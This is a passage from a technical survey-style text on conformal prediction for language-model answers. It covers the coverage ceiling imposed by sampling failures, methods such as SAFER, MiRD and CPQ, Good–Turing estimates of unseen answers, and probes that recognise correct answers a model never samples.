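P(the set contains an admissible answer) ≤ P(the samples contain an admissible answer)

Reporting every sample reaches the ceiling exactly, and removing anything can only lower coverage.

The same limit applies to truth probes. In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, the perfect selector's 44.3% is the coverage ceiling, so even a flawless probe with very large prediction sets could not have covered more of their questions. A fact that the model encodes but never states in its samples lowers the ceiling as much as a fact the model lacks.

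The ceiling depends on the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the marking rule.

Total failure has two parts. Let p be the probability of a sampling failure, and let q be the probability of a selection failure when the samples do contain an admissible answer. Then

P(failure) = p + (1 − p) · q

If p is 20% and q is 6.25%, total failure is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0625, or 25%. A better probe could remove at most 5 of those 25 percentage points, and the other 20 need different candidates. Rearranging the equation shows how accurate the filter has to be. To keep total failure at or below a target risk α, it needs

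q ≤ (α − p) / (1 − p)

As α approaches p, the filter can afford fewer and fewer mistakes, and when α is below p no filter is good enough.

### When the threshold stays finite

In practice p is unknown, so we have to estimate it from the calibration questions. Suppose there are 499 of them, and the samples for 99 contain no admissible answer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* gives each of those 99 questions an infinite nonconformity score. Each of the other 400, which we call answerable, gets the score of its best-scoring admissible sample.

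The threshold is the score in position k = ⌈500 × (1 − α)⌉. It is finite only if k is at most 400, so the lowest attainable target risk is 20%. For m sampling failures among n calibration questions, the general formula is

lowest attainable target risk = (m + 1) / (n + 1)

which here is (99 + 1) / 500. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the new question is a sampling failure too.

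| Target risk | Position of the threshold | Answerable questions that must keep a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 405th | no finite threshold |
| 20% | 400th | 100% |
| 25% | 375th | 93.75% |
| 30% | 350th | 87.5% |
| 40% | 300th | 75% |

At a target risk of 25%, the threshold is the 375th of the 400 finite scores, so 93.75% of the answerable questions must keep a correct answer. At 20%, the worst-scoring correct answer sets the threshold for every question, which makes the sets larger. At 19%, the threshold is infinite, and even returning all the samples would miss the target because that covers only about 80% of questions. The remaining options are to abstain or to guarantee lower coverage.

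The threshold can be finite even when the target is unattainable, because the calibration set only estimates the ceiling. Suppose the true rate of sampling failure is 22% and the target risk is 20%. About 13% of calibration sets of this size would contain 99 or fewer failures and produce a finite threshold, even though coverage can't exceed 78%. The conformal guarantee still holds, because it averages over calibration sets and counts an infinite threshold as full coverage. But a user with one of these finite-threshold sets would get at most 78% coverage instead of the target 80%, so anyone working close to the ceiling needs a safety margin.

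### Computing a minimum risk level

The feasibility-aware method of Li and colleagues computes the lowest attainable risk before choosing a threshold. Their formula, m / (n + 1), gives 99/500, or 19.8%, in the example. This is slightly too low. In their derivation, they average over the calibration questions and the new question, and propose to count the new question as a failure, but their final formula leaves that failure out.

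Their threshold rule does include it. Let F be the number of calibration questions whose prediction sets contain no admissible answer. The rule accepts a threshold only if

(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Even if the sets keep every sample, F is 99, so α must be at least 20%. A target risk of 19.9% would be feasible according to the formula, but no threshold would satisfy the rule.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* makes the same omission. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* requires 1 − α to be below the fraction of calibration questions with a correct sample. That fraction is 400/499, or 80.2%, so this version also sets the limit slightly too high. The error in the formula is 1 / (n + 1), which is only 0.05 percentage points for the 2,000 calibration questions that Li and colleagues normally use. With 49 calibration questions, it would be 2 points.

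Apart from this, the method agrees with the one that uses infinite scores. At a target risk of 25%, the rule allows F to be at most 124. Sampling failures account for 99 of these, so at most 25 can be selection failures. At least 375 of the 400 answerable questions must therefore keep a correct answer. Li and colleagues call the procedure learn-then-test, but its guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, unlike the PAC guarantee of Conformal Language Modeling.

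The tests covered six datasets, including medical and financial questions, and five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 20 samples per question. When the target risk was below the computed minimum, coverage usually fell short of the target. When it was above the minimum, coverage closely followed or exceeded the target. The pattern was the same under three marking thresholds, although the minimum changed. Removing parts of the scoring function had little effect on coverage but changed the size of the sets, as expected with split conformal prediction.

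Li and colleagues also compared the ceiling with the accuracy of a single answer, found by searching for the most probable reply. The ceiling was generally higher, and the gap grew as the marking became stricter. They conclude that a model whose top answer is wrong can often still give a right one. This is true of what the model can produce, but some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses.

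### Calibrating the number of samples

Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, choose how many samples to draw before they filter anything. They use α for the risk of sampling failure alone and β for the risk of selection failure on answerable questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw up to M answers to each calibration question. For every budget from 1 to M, count the questions with no admissible answer among that many draws.
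2. Convert each count into an upper limit on the true failure rate, using the Clopper–Pearson method. The limit is the highest rate at which so few failures would still have a probability of at least 5%.
3. Use the smallest budget whose limit is no higher than α. If even M draws are not enough, abstain.
4. Discard the calibration questions that have no admissible answer within the chosen budget, and use the rest to set a threshold with selection risk β.

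The abstention in step 3 applies to the whole task. If the calibration set shows that α is unattainable, the method returns no sets, even for easy questions.

SAFER can try many budgets without the usual correction for multiple tests, because extra draws can only reduce the number of failures. It can choose an inadequate budget only if the limit for the largest inadequate budget is wrong, which happens with probability at most 5%.

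As in SCOPE-Gen, the filtering stage can discard failed questions because the sampling stage has already accounted for them. If at least a share 1 − α of questions are answerable and the filter keeps a correct answer for at least a share 1 − β of those, total failure is at most

1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ

Suppose the 99 failures out of 499 in the example remain after the maximum number of draws. The Clopper–Pearson limit is then about 23%, so SAFER would abstain if the user set α to 20%. The limit is about 3 points above the observed failure rate to protect against the lucky calibration sets described above. Guaranteeing a total failure rate of at most 25% would require a β of about 2.6%, so 391 of the 400 answerable questions would have to keep a correct answer instead of 375.

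Wang and colleagues' proof doesn't quite establish their claim that the bound on total failure holds for at least 95% of calibration sets. The limit on sampling failure holds for 95% of calibration sets, but the filtering threshold controls selection failure only on average over them. For a particular calibration set, selection failure could be well above β. A stricter threshold, such as the one from Vovk's binomial formula, would close this gap.

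The measured average failure rates stayed below the bound. On TriviaQA, with α and β both at 5%, the bound is 9.75%, and five models had average failure rates between 7.7% and 8.9%. On CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, with α at 25% and β at 5%, the bound is 28.75%, and the average failure rates ranged from 23.5% to 27.6%.

They also tested TRON, the earlier two-stage method, on test data that included questions with no correct sample. With OpenChat-3.5 on TriviaQA and a 3% target for sampling failure, TRON's failure rate was above 6%, while SAFER's stayed within the target. TRON exceeded the target because its calibration assumes that enough sampling will always produce a correct answer. Filtering made SAFER's sets moderately smaller. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a β of 10% reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

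### Bounding the two risks separately

MiRD, the method of Hu and colleagues, also separates the two risks, but both of its guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. The probability of sampling failure is at most the average of (m + 1) / (n + 1), which is 20% in the example. Hu and colleagues then set a filtering threshold with selection risk β and combine the two limits. Their simpler bound is the sum of the limits, and their tighter bound is the sum minus the product, as in SAFER.

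MiRD differs from other methods in that it keeps failed calibration questions when it sets the threshold, and scores their reference answers even though the model never sampled them. This gives every calibration question a score but doesn't add the reference answer to any candidate set.

The general proof assumes that, given that the new question is answerable, the score of its best admissible sample is exchangeable with all the calibration scores. Exchangeability of the questions does not guarantee this, because the calibration set mixes answerable and unanswerable questions while the new question is known to be answerable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than the usual one.

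For the score they use, the assumption is false whenever a calibration question fails. That score is one minus the frequency of the answer's cluster, so it is exactly 1 for a reference answer that was never sampled and below 1 for any sampled answer. In the example, 99 of the 499 calibration scores would be 1, a value that the new question's score can't take.

The guarantee still holds because the error can only make the sets larger. MiRD explains in an appendix that adding scores of 1 can only raise the threshold compared with calibrating on the answerable questions alone, so selection failure stays at or below β.

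This does not hold for a truth probe. In the Volvo example, the probe scored the unsampled reference answer, "Volvo Buses", at 0.465 and the sampled answer, "Volvo", at only 0.080. If the nonconformity score is one minus the probe's output, MiRD would record 0.535 for this question, but the set includes "Volvo" only when the threshold is at least 0.920. If many calibration questions were like this, the threshold would be too low, and selection failure could exceed β.

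Separate bounds can also overstate the total failure rate. In the example, a β of 25% puts MiRD's threshold at the 375th score, the same threshold that infinite scores would give. The ordinary conformal argument then limits total failure to 25%. MiRD's tighter bound is 0.20 + 0.25 − 0.05, or 40%, because it adds the sampling failures even though the threshold already allows for them.

The table shows what each method would do with these 499 calibration questions if the user wanted a total failure rate of at most 25%. The MiRD entries use frequency scores and the tighter bound.

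| Method | Lowest total failure rate it can promise | Answerable questions that must keep a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scores | 20% | 375 of 400 |
| Feasibility-aware method | 20% (19.8% by its own formula) | 375 of 400 |
| SAFER | about 23% | 391 of 400 |
| MiRD | 20% | 400 of 400 |

MiRD keeps every sample here because its β would have to be 6.25%, which places the threshold at the 469th score, one of the 99 scores equal to 1. It would therefore return larger sets than the method with infinite scores, with the same guarantee.

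Hu and colleagues tested MiRD on three datasets with eight models, though not every model on every dataset. Its limit on sampling failure was very close to the measured rate. With 20 samples per TriviaQA question and answers marked by the entailment rule, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 had a sampling failure rate of 4.50%, and MiRD's limit was 4.54%. Clopper–Pearson limits were necessarily higher for every model because they protect against unlucky calibration sets and MiRD's limit doesn't.

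The rate of selection failure also stayed below its target for all eight models on TriviaQA. MiRD's sets were larger than those of ConU, which discards questions on which sampling failed. The researchers argue that the extra size is informative because MiRD's sets grew more when the model's top answer was wrong. Set size could therefore help a user judge how far to trust a set, but it doesn't identify the questions on which sampling failed.

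### How low the ceiling can be

In measurements that Azizi published in November 2026, the ceiling kept Qwen3-8B below a 90% coverage target on three datasets. With 50 samples per question, coverage was 81.1% on TriviaQA, 53.3% on PopQA and 36.7% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. Each figure equals the ceiling, so the filter never removed the only correct candidate. The table adds two other small models and OpenNQ, a set of real Google queries, and coverage equals the ceiling in every cell.

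| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

The test sets are small, with 90 questions each for TriviaQA and OpenNQ and 150 each for the other two, so individual figures could easily be off by several percentage points. The general result is clearer, with coverage matching the ceiling in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset that Azizi tested. Both exceptions came from a dataset of ambiguous instructions, where coverage was 93.5% against a ceiling of 100% and 85.9% against a ceiling of 88.0%.

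Azizi gives failed calibration questions a score of 1, the highest on the scale, instead of infinity. The threshold therefore stays finite even when the target is impossible, and the output includes no warning. Qwen3-8B's sets for SimpleQA averaged only 1.77 candidates. A user would see one or two names, calibrated for a 90% target, and nearly two-thirds of the time none would be correct. With infinite scores, calibration would have shown that the target was out of reach.

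A larger model helps only modestly. When Azizi drew new samples for the same questions, the share with a matching answer rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. Even with the larger model, only 36.6% of SimpleQA questions and 57.4% of PopQA questions had a match.

Hu and colleagues report more encouraging results. With five samples per TriviaQA question, the ceiling rose from 82.2% for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 93.1% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The two comparisons differ in model family, questions and marking rule, so we can't tell from them how much scale helps in general. These models are far smaller than the strongest current ones, whose ceilings on the same questions could be much higher.

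### Selecting questions the model can probably answer

If the ceiling is too low across all questions, a user could ask for prediction sets only on the more promising ones. Azizi trains a classifier to predict, before the model generates anything, whether its samples will include a correct answer. The classifier uses an embedding of the question and simple features such as its length, first word and number of capitalised words. Azizi then calibrates the threshold only on the group of questions the classifier predicts are answerable, called a stratum, and returns sets only for new questions in that stratum.

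Let ρ be the share of questions in the stratum that turn out to have no correct sample. Coverage within the stratum satisfies

1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ρ

The upper limit is the coverage ceiling applied to the stratum, so the target still cannot be met if ρ is greater than α. The lower limit comes from the usual conformal argument. Because Azizi gives failed questions finite scores, some of them may fall at or below the threshold, and subtracting ρ allows for the worst case. Infinite scores would make this subtraction unnecessary as long as ρ was comfortably below α.

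Averaged over 78 runs, coverage was 74% in the stratum and 65% over all questions, against a target of 90%. Given Azizi's limits, coverage of 74% implies that roughly 16% to 26% of the selected questions had no correct sample. The 9-point difference compares an easier group of questions with the full population, and doesn't mean that the method improved any answers. Users get no set for the questions left out, so Azizi recommends reporting the share of questions selected as well.

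The classifier was weak, with an average AUROC of 0.67. In another 42 runs, it performed too poorly to use or the data contained only one kind of question. Azizi substituted the true labels in those cases, which raises the average coverage in the stratum to 83%, but a real user wouldn't have those labels. PopQA benefited most from the selection, yet 19 of its 20 runs still failed Azizi's check against the target.

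Part of what the classifier learns carries over to other models. Azizi trained classifiers on one model's successes and failures and used them to predict another's. The average AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.78, and pairs of models agreed on about 81% of questions. Azizi trained and tested the classifiers on the same questions, so these figures don't show how well the classifiers would work on new questions. But the agreement fits what Ashuach and colleagues found with probes that read only the question.

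## Estimating how much remains unseen

Calibration can estimate what share of questions have no correct answer among their samples, but it can't identify those questions. If many of the answers sampled for a single question appear only once, the model can probably produce others, and one of them may be correct. The total probability that the model gives to answers not yet sampled is called the missing mass, and statisticians have a standard way to estimate it.

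### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a model answers a question 20 times, and grouping the replies leaves six different answers with counts of 9, 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of draws that produced an answer seen exactly once. If N₁ is the number of such answers and t is the number of draws, then

missing mass ≈ N₁ / t

Here the estimate is 2/20, so the next draw has about a 10% chance of producing a new answer.

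Alan Turing developed the method while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

One way to see why it works is to imagine a 21st draw. That draw produces a new answer exactly when its answer appears only once among all 21. Any of the 21 draws is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of draws whose answer appears once. But this chance is also the expected missing mass after 20 draws. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, gives the result as a formula:

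(expected N₁ in t + 1 draws) / (t + 1) = Σ p(1 − p)^t

The sum runs over all possible answers. Each term is an answer's probability, p, multiplied by the chance that t draws all miss it.

On average, the estimate from 20 draws matches the missing mass after 19, so it is slightly too high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies the method to training data, cites a proof that this bias is at most one divided by the number of draws, or 0.05 here.

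Random error is a bigger problem. The same paper bounds the total error for any distribution, but for 20 draws at 95% confidence the bound is 1.18, which is useless because the missing mass can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 2,600 draws. Typical errors are smaller than the bound, but the estimate is still coarse. If one of the two answers that appeared only once had instead been another copy of the most common answer, the estimate would have been 0.05 instead of 0.10.

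Grouping errors also affect the estimate. If the grouping rule wrongly split an answer seen twice into two wordings, each seen once, N₁ would rise from 2 to 4 and the estimate would double to 0.20.

A similar formula estimates how much another draw would help. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, derive it from N₂, the number of answers seen exactly twice:

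change in missing mass ≈ −2N₂ / t²

In the example, this is −2 × 2 / 20², or −0.01, so a 21st draw would lower the missing mass from about 0.10 to about 0.09. The formula follows from the sum above, where one more draw reduces an answer's expected contribution from p(1 − p)^t to p(1 − p)^(t+1), a fall of p²(1 − p)^t. Multiplying this fall by (t + 1)(t + 2)/2 gives the probability that the answer appears exactly twice in t + 2 draws. The exact formula therefore uses counts from t + 2 draws and divides by (t + 1)(t + 2), which Noorani and colleagues approximate as t².

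### An "everything else" label

Their method, Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ), uses both estimates:

1. Sample answers until the estimated gain from another draw is small. A separate part of the calibration data sets the cut-off, so that the average number of draws stays within a budget.
2. Add one more candidate, called "everything else", which stands for every answer the model did not sample.
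3. Give each sampled answer a nonconformity score of one minus its estimated probability, and give the label a score of two minus the missing mass.
4. Choose a threshold by the usual split conformal rule. If the samples for a calibration question lack the correct answer, use the label's score for that question.

(The printed stopping formula has its inequality reversed. The estimated change is negative and rises towards zero, so sampling should stop when it rises above the cut-off.)

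In their experiments, Noorani and colleagues scale the observed frequencies so that the probabilities of seen and unseen answers add up to 1. In the example, the most common answer's share falls from 9/20 to 0.405, which gives it a score of 0.595. The two answers seen once score 0.955 each, and the label scores 1.90. The label always scores worse than every sampled answer, so it enters a set only after all of them, though it enters sooner when the missing mass is higher.

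In the earlier example, 99 of the 499 calibration questions have no correct sample. At a target risk of 10%, the method with infinite scores had no finite threshold, but CPQ's threshold is the 450th smallest score. The scores of the 400 correct sampled answers come first, so this is the 50th smallest of the 99 label scores. A new question gets the label if its estimated missing mass is at least as high as that of the calibration question with this score. CPQ can therefore mark some questions as doubtful and return ordinary sets for the rest. At a target risk of 25%, the threshold is below 1 and no set includes the label.

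Noorani and colleagues prove that, under exchangeability, with probability at least 1 − α the set contains the correct answer if it was sampled, or the label if it was not. As in other split conformal methods, bad estimates don't break the guarantee, but bad estimates of the missing mass make the label appear more often. Users therefore need to see both the coverage and the share of sets that contain the label, just as they need the abstention rate for Generative Prediction Sets.

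### How often the label appears

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ with Mixtral-8x7B on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and with LLaMA-3-8B on two other tasks, identifying shapes from drawing instructions and reasoning about dates. They compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen. The table gives the share of sets that included the label.

| Task | Target coverage | CPQ | SCOPE-Gen | Conformal Language Modeling |
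|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90% | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 16% | 61% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 48% | 56% | 74% |
| Shapes | 60% | 7% | 38% | 40% |
| Shapes | 90% | 76% | 93% | 77% |
| Dates | 70% | 25% | 51% | 32% |
| Dates | 90% | 72% | 92% | 63% |

At the 95% target on GSM8K, CPQ's coverage was 95% and 16% of its sets included the label, so at least 79% contained the correct answer itself. The label becomes common once the target exceeds the coverage ceiling, which is why its frequency jumps between the 90% and 97% targets.

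CPQ's advantage mostly disappears on the harder tasks when the coverage target is high. With a 90% target, CPQ used the label about as often as Conformal Language Modeling on shapes and more often on dates, although Conformal Language Modeling reached only 84% coverage on dates.

Neither of the other methods includes such a label. Noorani and colleagues added it to both, so the results depend partly on how they did so. The figures are also noisy. The GSM8K experiment used only 300 questions, and the 16% has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across random splits.

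### A model can be consistently wrong

Suppose all 20 replies to the Volvo question are "BMW". The estimated missing mass is zero because no answer appears exactly once, yet the correct answer is absent. That estimate may be too low, since a model that gives other answers 14% of the time would still produce 20 identical replies about one time in 20. More draws would correct that error. But if the model produces only "BMW", its missing mass really is zero, and more draws would not turn up the correct answer.

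Missing mass describes the model's distribution, but the user wants to know whether the samples include the true answer. For each possible answer y, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives y, and let p(y) be the probability that y is correct. The missing mass is the sum of π(y) over the unseen answers, and the probability that the samples lack the true answer is the sum of p(y) over the same answers. These sums are guaranteed to be equal only if π(y) equals p(y) for every answer. This requires, among other things, that answers the model gives with 70% probability are correct 70% of the time.

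Noorani and colleagues use this assumption to derive their scores and stopping rule, but the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on it. The guarantee still holds if the model is wrong, but their method may put the label on the wrong questions.

Two of Azizi's trivia questions illustrate this. For the Museum of Bags and Purses, the model gave two wrong cities many times each, so the estimate is zero even though the correct answer was missing. For the director of *Touching the Void*, nearly every reply was correct, but two wrong names appeared once each, so the estimate is 2/50, or 0.04. A rule that flags the question with more estimated missing mass would therefore flag the *Touching the Void* question, even though its samples included the correct answer.

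CPQ's stopping rule can end sampling too early. After three identical replies, no answer has appeared exactly twice, so the estimated gain from another draw is zero and the rule, taken literally, would stop there. It would draw very few answers whether the model keeps repeating the same mistake or always answers correctly.

Such repeated mistakes are not rare. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that has the same meaning as all 15 further samples, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero for every such question. They counted these errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be undetectable by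 sampling.

Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which measures how evenly samples are spread across different meanings. It separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54. An AUROC below 0.5 is possible because self-consistent errors have no spread, while some correct answers have samples that differ in meaning.

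Probes on hidden states did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained on the same dataset, though they too did worse on these than on inconsistent errors. A different model can also help. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues improved detection in every main comparison by combining the original probe with one on another model's hidden states. This helps find errors, but it isn't evidence of what the original model knows.

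### Detecting absent answers

Azizi tested how well missing mass identifies questions whose samples lack the correct answer, using 29 combinations of model and dataset and 50 replies per question. The Good–Turing estimate of missing mass had an average AUROC of 0.550, barely better than chance. Even a classifier given only the question did better, reaching 0.649.

A trained detector did much better, at 0.780. It is a logistic regression on 15 features, including the sizes of the two largest clusters, the number of clusters, the share of refusals, and the disagreement within and between rewordings of the question. Azizi trained it on the combinations of model and dataset other than the one under test, but the training data could include the same questions answered by a different model. Since models tend to fail on the same questions, 0.780 may overstate how well the detector does on new ones.

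Azizi also used each score to decide when to attach a label indicating that the samples lacked the correct answer, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage counts a correctly attached label as a success. Precision is the share of labelled sets whose samples lacked the correct answer. The table includes a rule based on disagreement among replies to the same rewording of a question.

| Rule | AUROC | Sets with the label | Precision | Coverage, counting the label |
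|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.780 | 45.9% | 56.9% | 92.4% |
| Disagreement within rewordings | 0.696 | 50.6% | 48.1% | 91.8% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.550 | 87.8% | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| CPQ's calibration step | n/a | 84.8% | 38.4% | 98.7% |

Without the label, coverage averaged 65.2%, so the samples lacked a correct answer for at most about 35% of questions. A rule that attached labels at random would have about that precision. The Good–Turing rule and CPQ's calibration step are only slightly more precise, and they reach high coverage mainly by labelling nearly every question.

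CPQ's calibration step labelled every set in 24 of the 29 combinations, and its scoring rule may be the reason. The label's score is two minus the estimated missing mass, so it is exactly 2 whenever no answer appears exactly once. In the example with 499 calibration questions, if at least 50 of the 99 failed questions have a missing-mass estimate of zero, the threshold is 2. No label score can exceed 2, so every new question gets the label. Azizi's low sampling temperature makes this more likely.

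Azizi used a fixed 50 replies instead of CPQ's stopping rule, so this did not test the complete method. CPQ may do better with more varied samples or on tasks like GSM8K. But the low AUROC doesn't depend on the calibration step, and no threshold can make a good detector out of a score that barely ranks the questions.

The trained detector is also unreliable. For roughly 20% of all questions, it applied its label even though the samples included a correct answer. In a small trial with a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, adding an abstention label raised average coverage from 68.9% to 97.8%, but the label appeared on 82% of the sets and was right for only 36% of those.

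### Counting unseen answers and unseen theorems

Other recent methods estimate how many different answers remain unseen, rather than their total probability. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, start from the formula

total number of answers ≈ kt / (t − N₁)

where k is the number of different answers seen so far. For the six answers in the example, this gives 6 × 20 / 18, or about 6.7. If no answer appears exactly once, the formula just returns k, and if every answer appears once, it divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with an estimate based on how strongly the replies entail one another. With ten samples, this brought estimates of semantic entropy closer to a reference computed from 100 samples in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

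*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar hybrid called SHADE and tests whether it can predict from a few replies how many different answers would appear in 100 replies. With five replies, SHADE was off by 2.9 answers on average, compared with 3.7 for Good–Turing and 4.2 for counting the answers seen.

A more accurate count did not always make errors easier to detect. With ten replies, SHADE's count was still more accurate than the simple one, with an average error of 3.0 instead of 3.7, but the simple count was slightly better at identifying wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.701 against 0.694. This would be expected if the number of answers a model can give is only loosely related to whether it is right.

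Estimates of unseen answers work better for questions about a whole field of knowledge. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked models 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, discarded any they could not verify, and counted how often each remaining theorem appeared. They then used a version of Good–Turing to estimate how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. By this method, called KnowSum, GPT-4o named 702 of an estimated 1,189 theorems, and LLaMA-3-70B named 1,432 of an estimated 1,706.

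The researchers conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. But for theorems and diseases, the share was above 50% in 21 of 36 cases across nine models and four ways of counting.

KnowSum avoids the problem of repeated mistakes by using databases to remove false answers before counting. This is possible when many correct answers exist and somebody can verify them. A user with a single unanswered question has no such check. KnowSum also predicts only what further sampling would reveal, so it misses facts that a model encodes but never states. It estimates that GPT-4o could name about 490 more theorems, but it can't identify them.

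### What an abstention can report

Some methods return a single answer or abstain, instead of returning a set. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) chooses an uncertainty threshold that limits the error rate among the answers the system returns. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors on calibration questions and computes an upper limit on the true error rate. It then picks the threshold that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping this limit below the target error rate. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

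Their proof requires thresholds fixed in advance and divides the permitted chance of error among them, but the algorithm they print omits both steps. With 10 errors among 200 accepted answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 8% when testing one threshold, but about 12% when testing 100.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* also bounds how often returned answers are correct. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions. If an abstention rule lets it answer half the questions and keeps three-quarters of the correct answers, then 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.50, or 90%, of the returned answers are correct. The formula treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy, so a strict guarantee would have to allow for sampling error. In tests on six datasets, the paper's method adjusted the model's confidence using changes in its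 hidden states, and an average of 75% of the returned answers were correct.

These rates describe groups of questions, as do coverage and abstentions. In Azizi's test, about 57% of the sets labelled by the trained detector lacked a correct answer, compared with at most about one in seven of the unlabelled sets. The message "The correct answer is not in this list" would therefore be wrong for about 43% of the labelled sets. A more accurate abstention message could report the two rates, as long as the new question resembles those in the test.

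A system can also report its estimate of the missing mass, as long as it describes the estimate as the chance that another sample would give a new answer. Users would then understand an estimate of zero to mean that the model keeps repeating its answers, not that those answers are right. An abstention also doesn't establish that the model lacks the fact. A model that encoded "Volvo Buses" but always answered "BMW" could produce the same samples as one that lacked the fact. A truth probe might give every sampled answer a low score in that case, which could alert users to a problem that the samples alone don't reveal.

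## Correct answers a model recognises but does not produce

If a model encodes the right answer but never samples it, a probe can detect this only after someone adds the answer to the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues added such answers in their experiment with 1,000 samples per question. Their results are the best-known evidence that models recognise answers they don't produce, but the added answers also differ from the sampled ones in ways other than correctness.

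### Adding the missing answer

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates and scored it with the same probe. On 9% of all questions, the model had never sampled the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. They then counted only the cases where no sample was correct in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. These made up 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those on which every sample was wrong.

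Answer probability did much worse. Adding the reference never raised its average K* (the share of questions with a perfect ranking) and lowered it in seven of the twelve combinations of model and relation. This was almost inevitable, because an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 draws must have a very low probability. P(True), in which the model judges a proposed answer, would be a more demanding comparison. It gave "Volvo Buses" a high score, but Gekhman and colleagues don't discuss it for this test. Output probabilities such as P(True) may therefore also identify some of the answers that the probe recognised.

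The table shows how often the probe's top-ranked candidate was correct, with and without the added reference.

| Model | Samples only | Reference added | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25.4% | 34.5% | 9.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.0% | 33.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.7% | 27.6% | 3.9 |
| Average | 23.7% | 32.0% | 8.3 |

Gekhman and colleagues say the gain can't be achieved because the models don't sample the answers. But the probe also limits accuracy. Adding the reference answer gives every question a correct candidate, so a perfect selector would score 100%, yet the probe still chooses a wrong answer 68% of the time.

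### Other reasons the added answer might rank first

Luck is not a plausible explanation. The models gave roughly 200 different wrong answers per marriage question on average, so a random score would put the added answer first only about once in 200 questions, far less often than one in eight.

A systematic preference is harder to rule out, because every wrong candidate comes from the model while the added correct answer comes from Wikidata, the database behind the questions. Any feature that distinguishes database entries from sampled text could therefore push the correct answer to the top, even if the model doesn't encode the fact.

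The probe could have learned from its training data to give higher scores to names written in the database's style. Gekhman and colleagues kept a training question only if the model's greedy answer exactly matched the database entry, so every correct example had the database's wording. They sampled the wrong examples at temperature 2, which tends to produce more oddly worded text. The probe could therefore have separated correct from wrong examples partly by their wording, which would also raise its score for the added reference answer. In the Volvo example, the added "Volvo Buses" scored far higher than the sampled "Volvo", although the judge accepted both. The model may encode the more precise answer, but a probe that gives higher scores to database wording would produce the same pattern.

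This effect may be small, since the prompt asks for a bare name and most wrong candidates are probably as tidy as "BMW". The probe is even less likely to favour strings merely because they are unusual. Its correct training examples were greedy answers, to which the model assigns high probability, so a probe that favoured improbable strings would have fitted the training data badly.

Surface features can nevertheless account for much of a probe's accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to choose among four sampled answers. On 39 questions that had both correct and incorrect samples, the probe chose correctly 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, was right 35 times. Many of the wrong answers were unfinished, which made them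 easy to spot. On new samples that all contained a readable answer, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions, but the surface selector still did about as well.

Elimination is also a bigger concern when some candidates come from outside the model's samples. If a model encodes that each of its own guesses is doubtful, and the probe therefore gives them all low scores, an outside name that doesn't trigger this doubt could rank first without any positive evidence for it. In the Volvo example, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored only 0.065, so an added company could outrank it with little support.

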